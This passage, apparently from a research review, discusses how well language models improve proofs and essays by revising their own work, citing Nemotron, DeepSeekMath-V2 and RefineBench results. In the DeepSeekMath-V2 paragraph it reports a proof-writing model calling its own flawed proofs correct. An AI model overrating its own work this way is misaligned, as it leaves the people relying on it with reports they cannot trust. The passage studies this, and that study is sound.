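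The model had accepted proofs for 5 problems after the first round, 12 after the second and 23 after the eighth. A panel of three other companies' models gave the accepted proofs 145 of a possible 161 points, so most of them were probably sound.

The evidence suggests that more attempts alone would not have achieved this. With a version of Nemotron trained further on proofs, doubling the number of first attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14, while a round of 128 revisions raised it from 7 to 12. The two comparisons used different rules for accepting a proof, and neither counts the computation used for checking, but the difference is large. Majority voting is not an alternative for proofs or essays.

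The improvement looks bigger than it would on a random set of problems. Moshkov and colleagues selected the problems using an earlier run of Nemotron, which had solved ten of them only between the third and eighth rounds. Revision mattered less at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where three versions of Nemotron worked together. The system won a gold medal with full marks on four problems, and three of those proofs came from the first round.

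The judges still consistently missed some flaws, even with extra checking. On a set of difficult proofs, the standard version of Nemotron judged each one eight times and approved 32% of the flawed proofs every time. At the olympiad, both Nemotron and the independent panel overrated the proofs for problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

Models may also need training before they can give themselves useful feedback. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for assessing its proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones. After this training, its proofs for olympiad problems improved substantially over up to seven revisions. DeepSeek's own verifier, which had also supplied the training signal, scored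 these proofs, but human experts confirmed that a version of the method that used more compute solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad.

### Open-ended writing

In a collection of about 159,000 real requests to ChatGPT, Lee and colleagues found that roughly one in ten asked for some kind of text refinement. But there is much less evidence about self-feedback on essays and letters than on mathematics. Stav and colleagues left long-form writing out of their study, and *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still relies on the 2023 *Self-Refine* scores when it says that gains are largest on tasks judged by preference. Some of those gains came from flawed initial prompts.

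The most encouraging recent results are in law. On *RefineBench*'s legal questions, most of which call for an essay, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points from revising without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. GPT-5 improved little on law and more on mathematics. A bar exam essay has to cover every legal issue in a story, so a second reading may turn up issues the first answer missed. But there are only about 140 law questions, so 7.8 points amounts to about 11 questions. With 11 subjects and several models, a few large gains could also arise by chance. A longer revision is also likely to meet more checklist requirements simply because of its length.

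The best-controlled evidence on writing without such a checklist is still the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a small model improved much more with a critic trained for it than when it was simply asked to revise.
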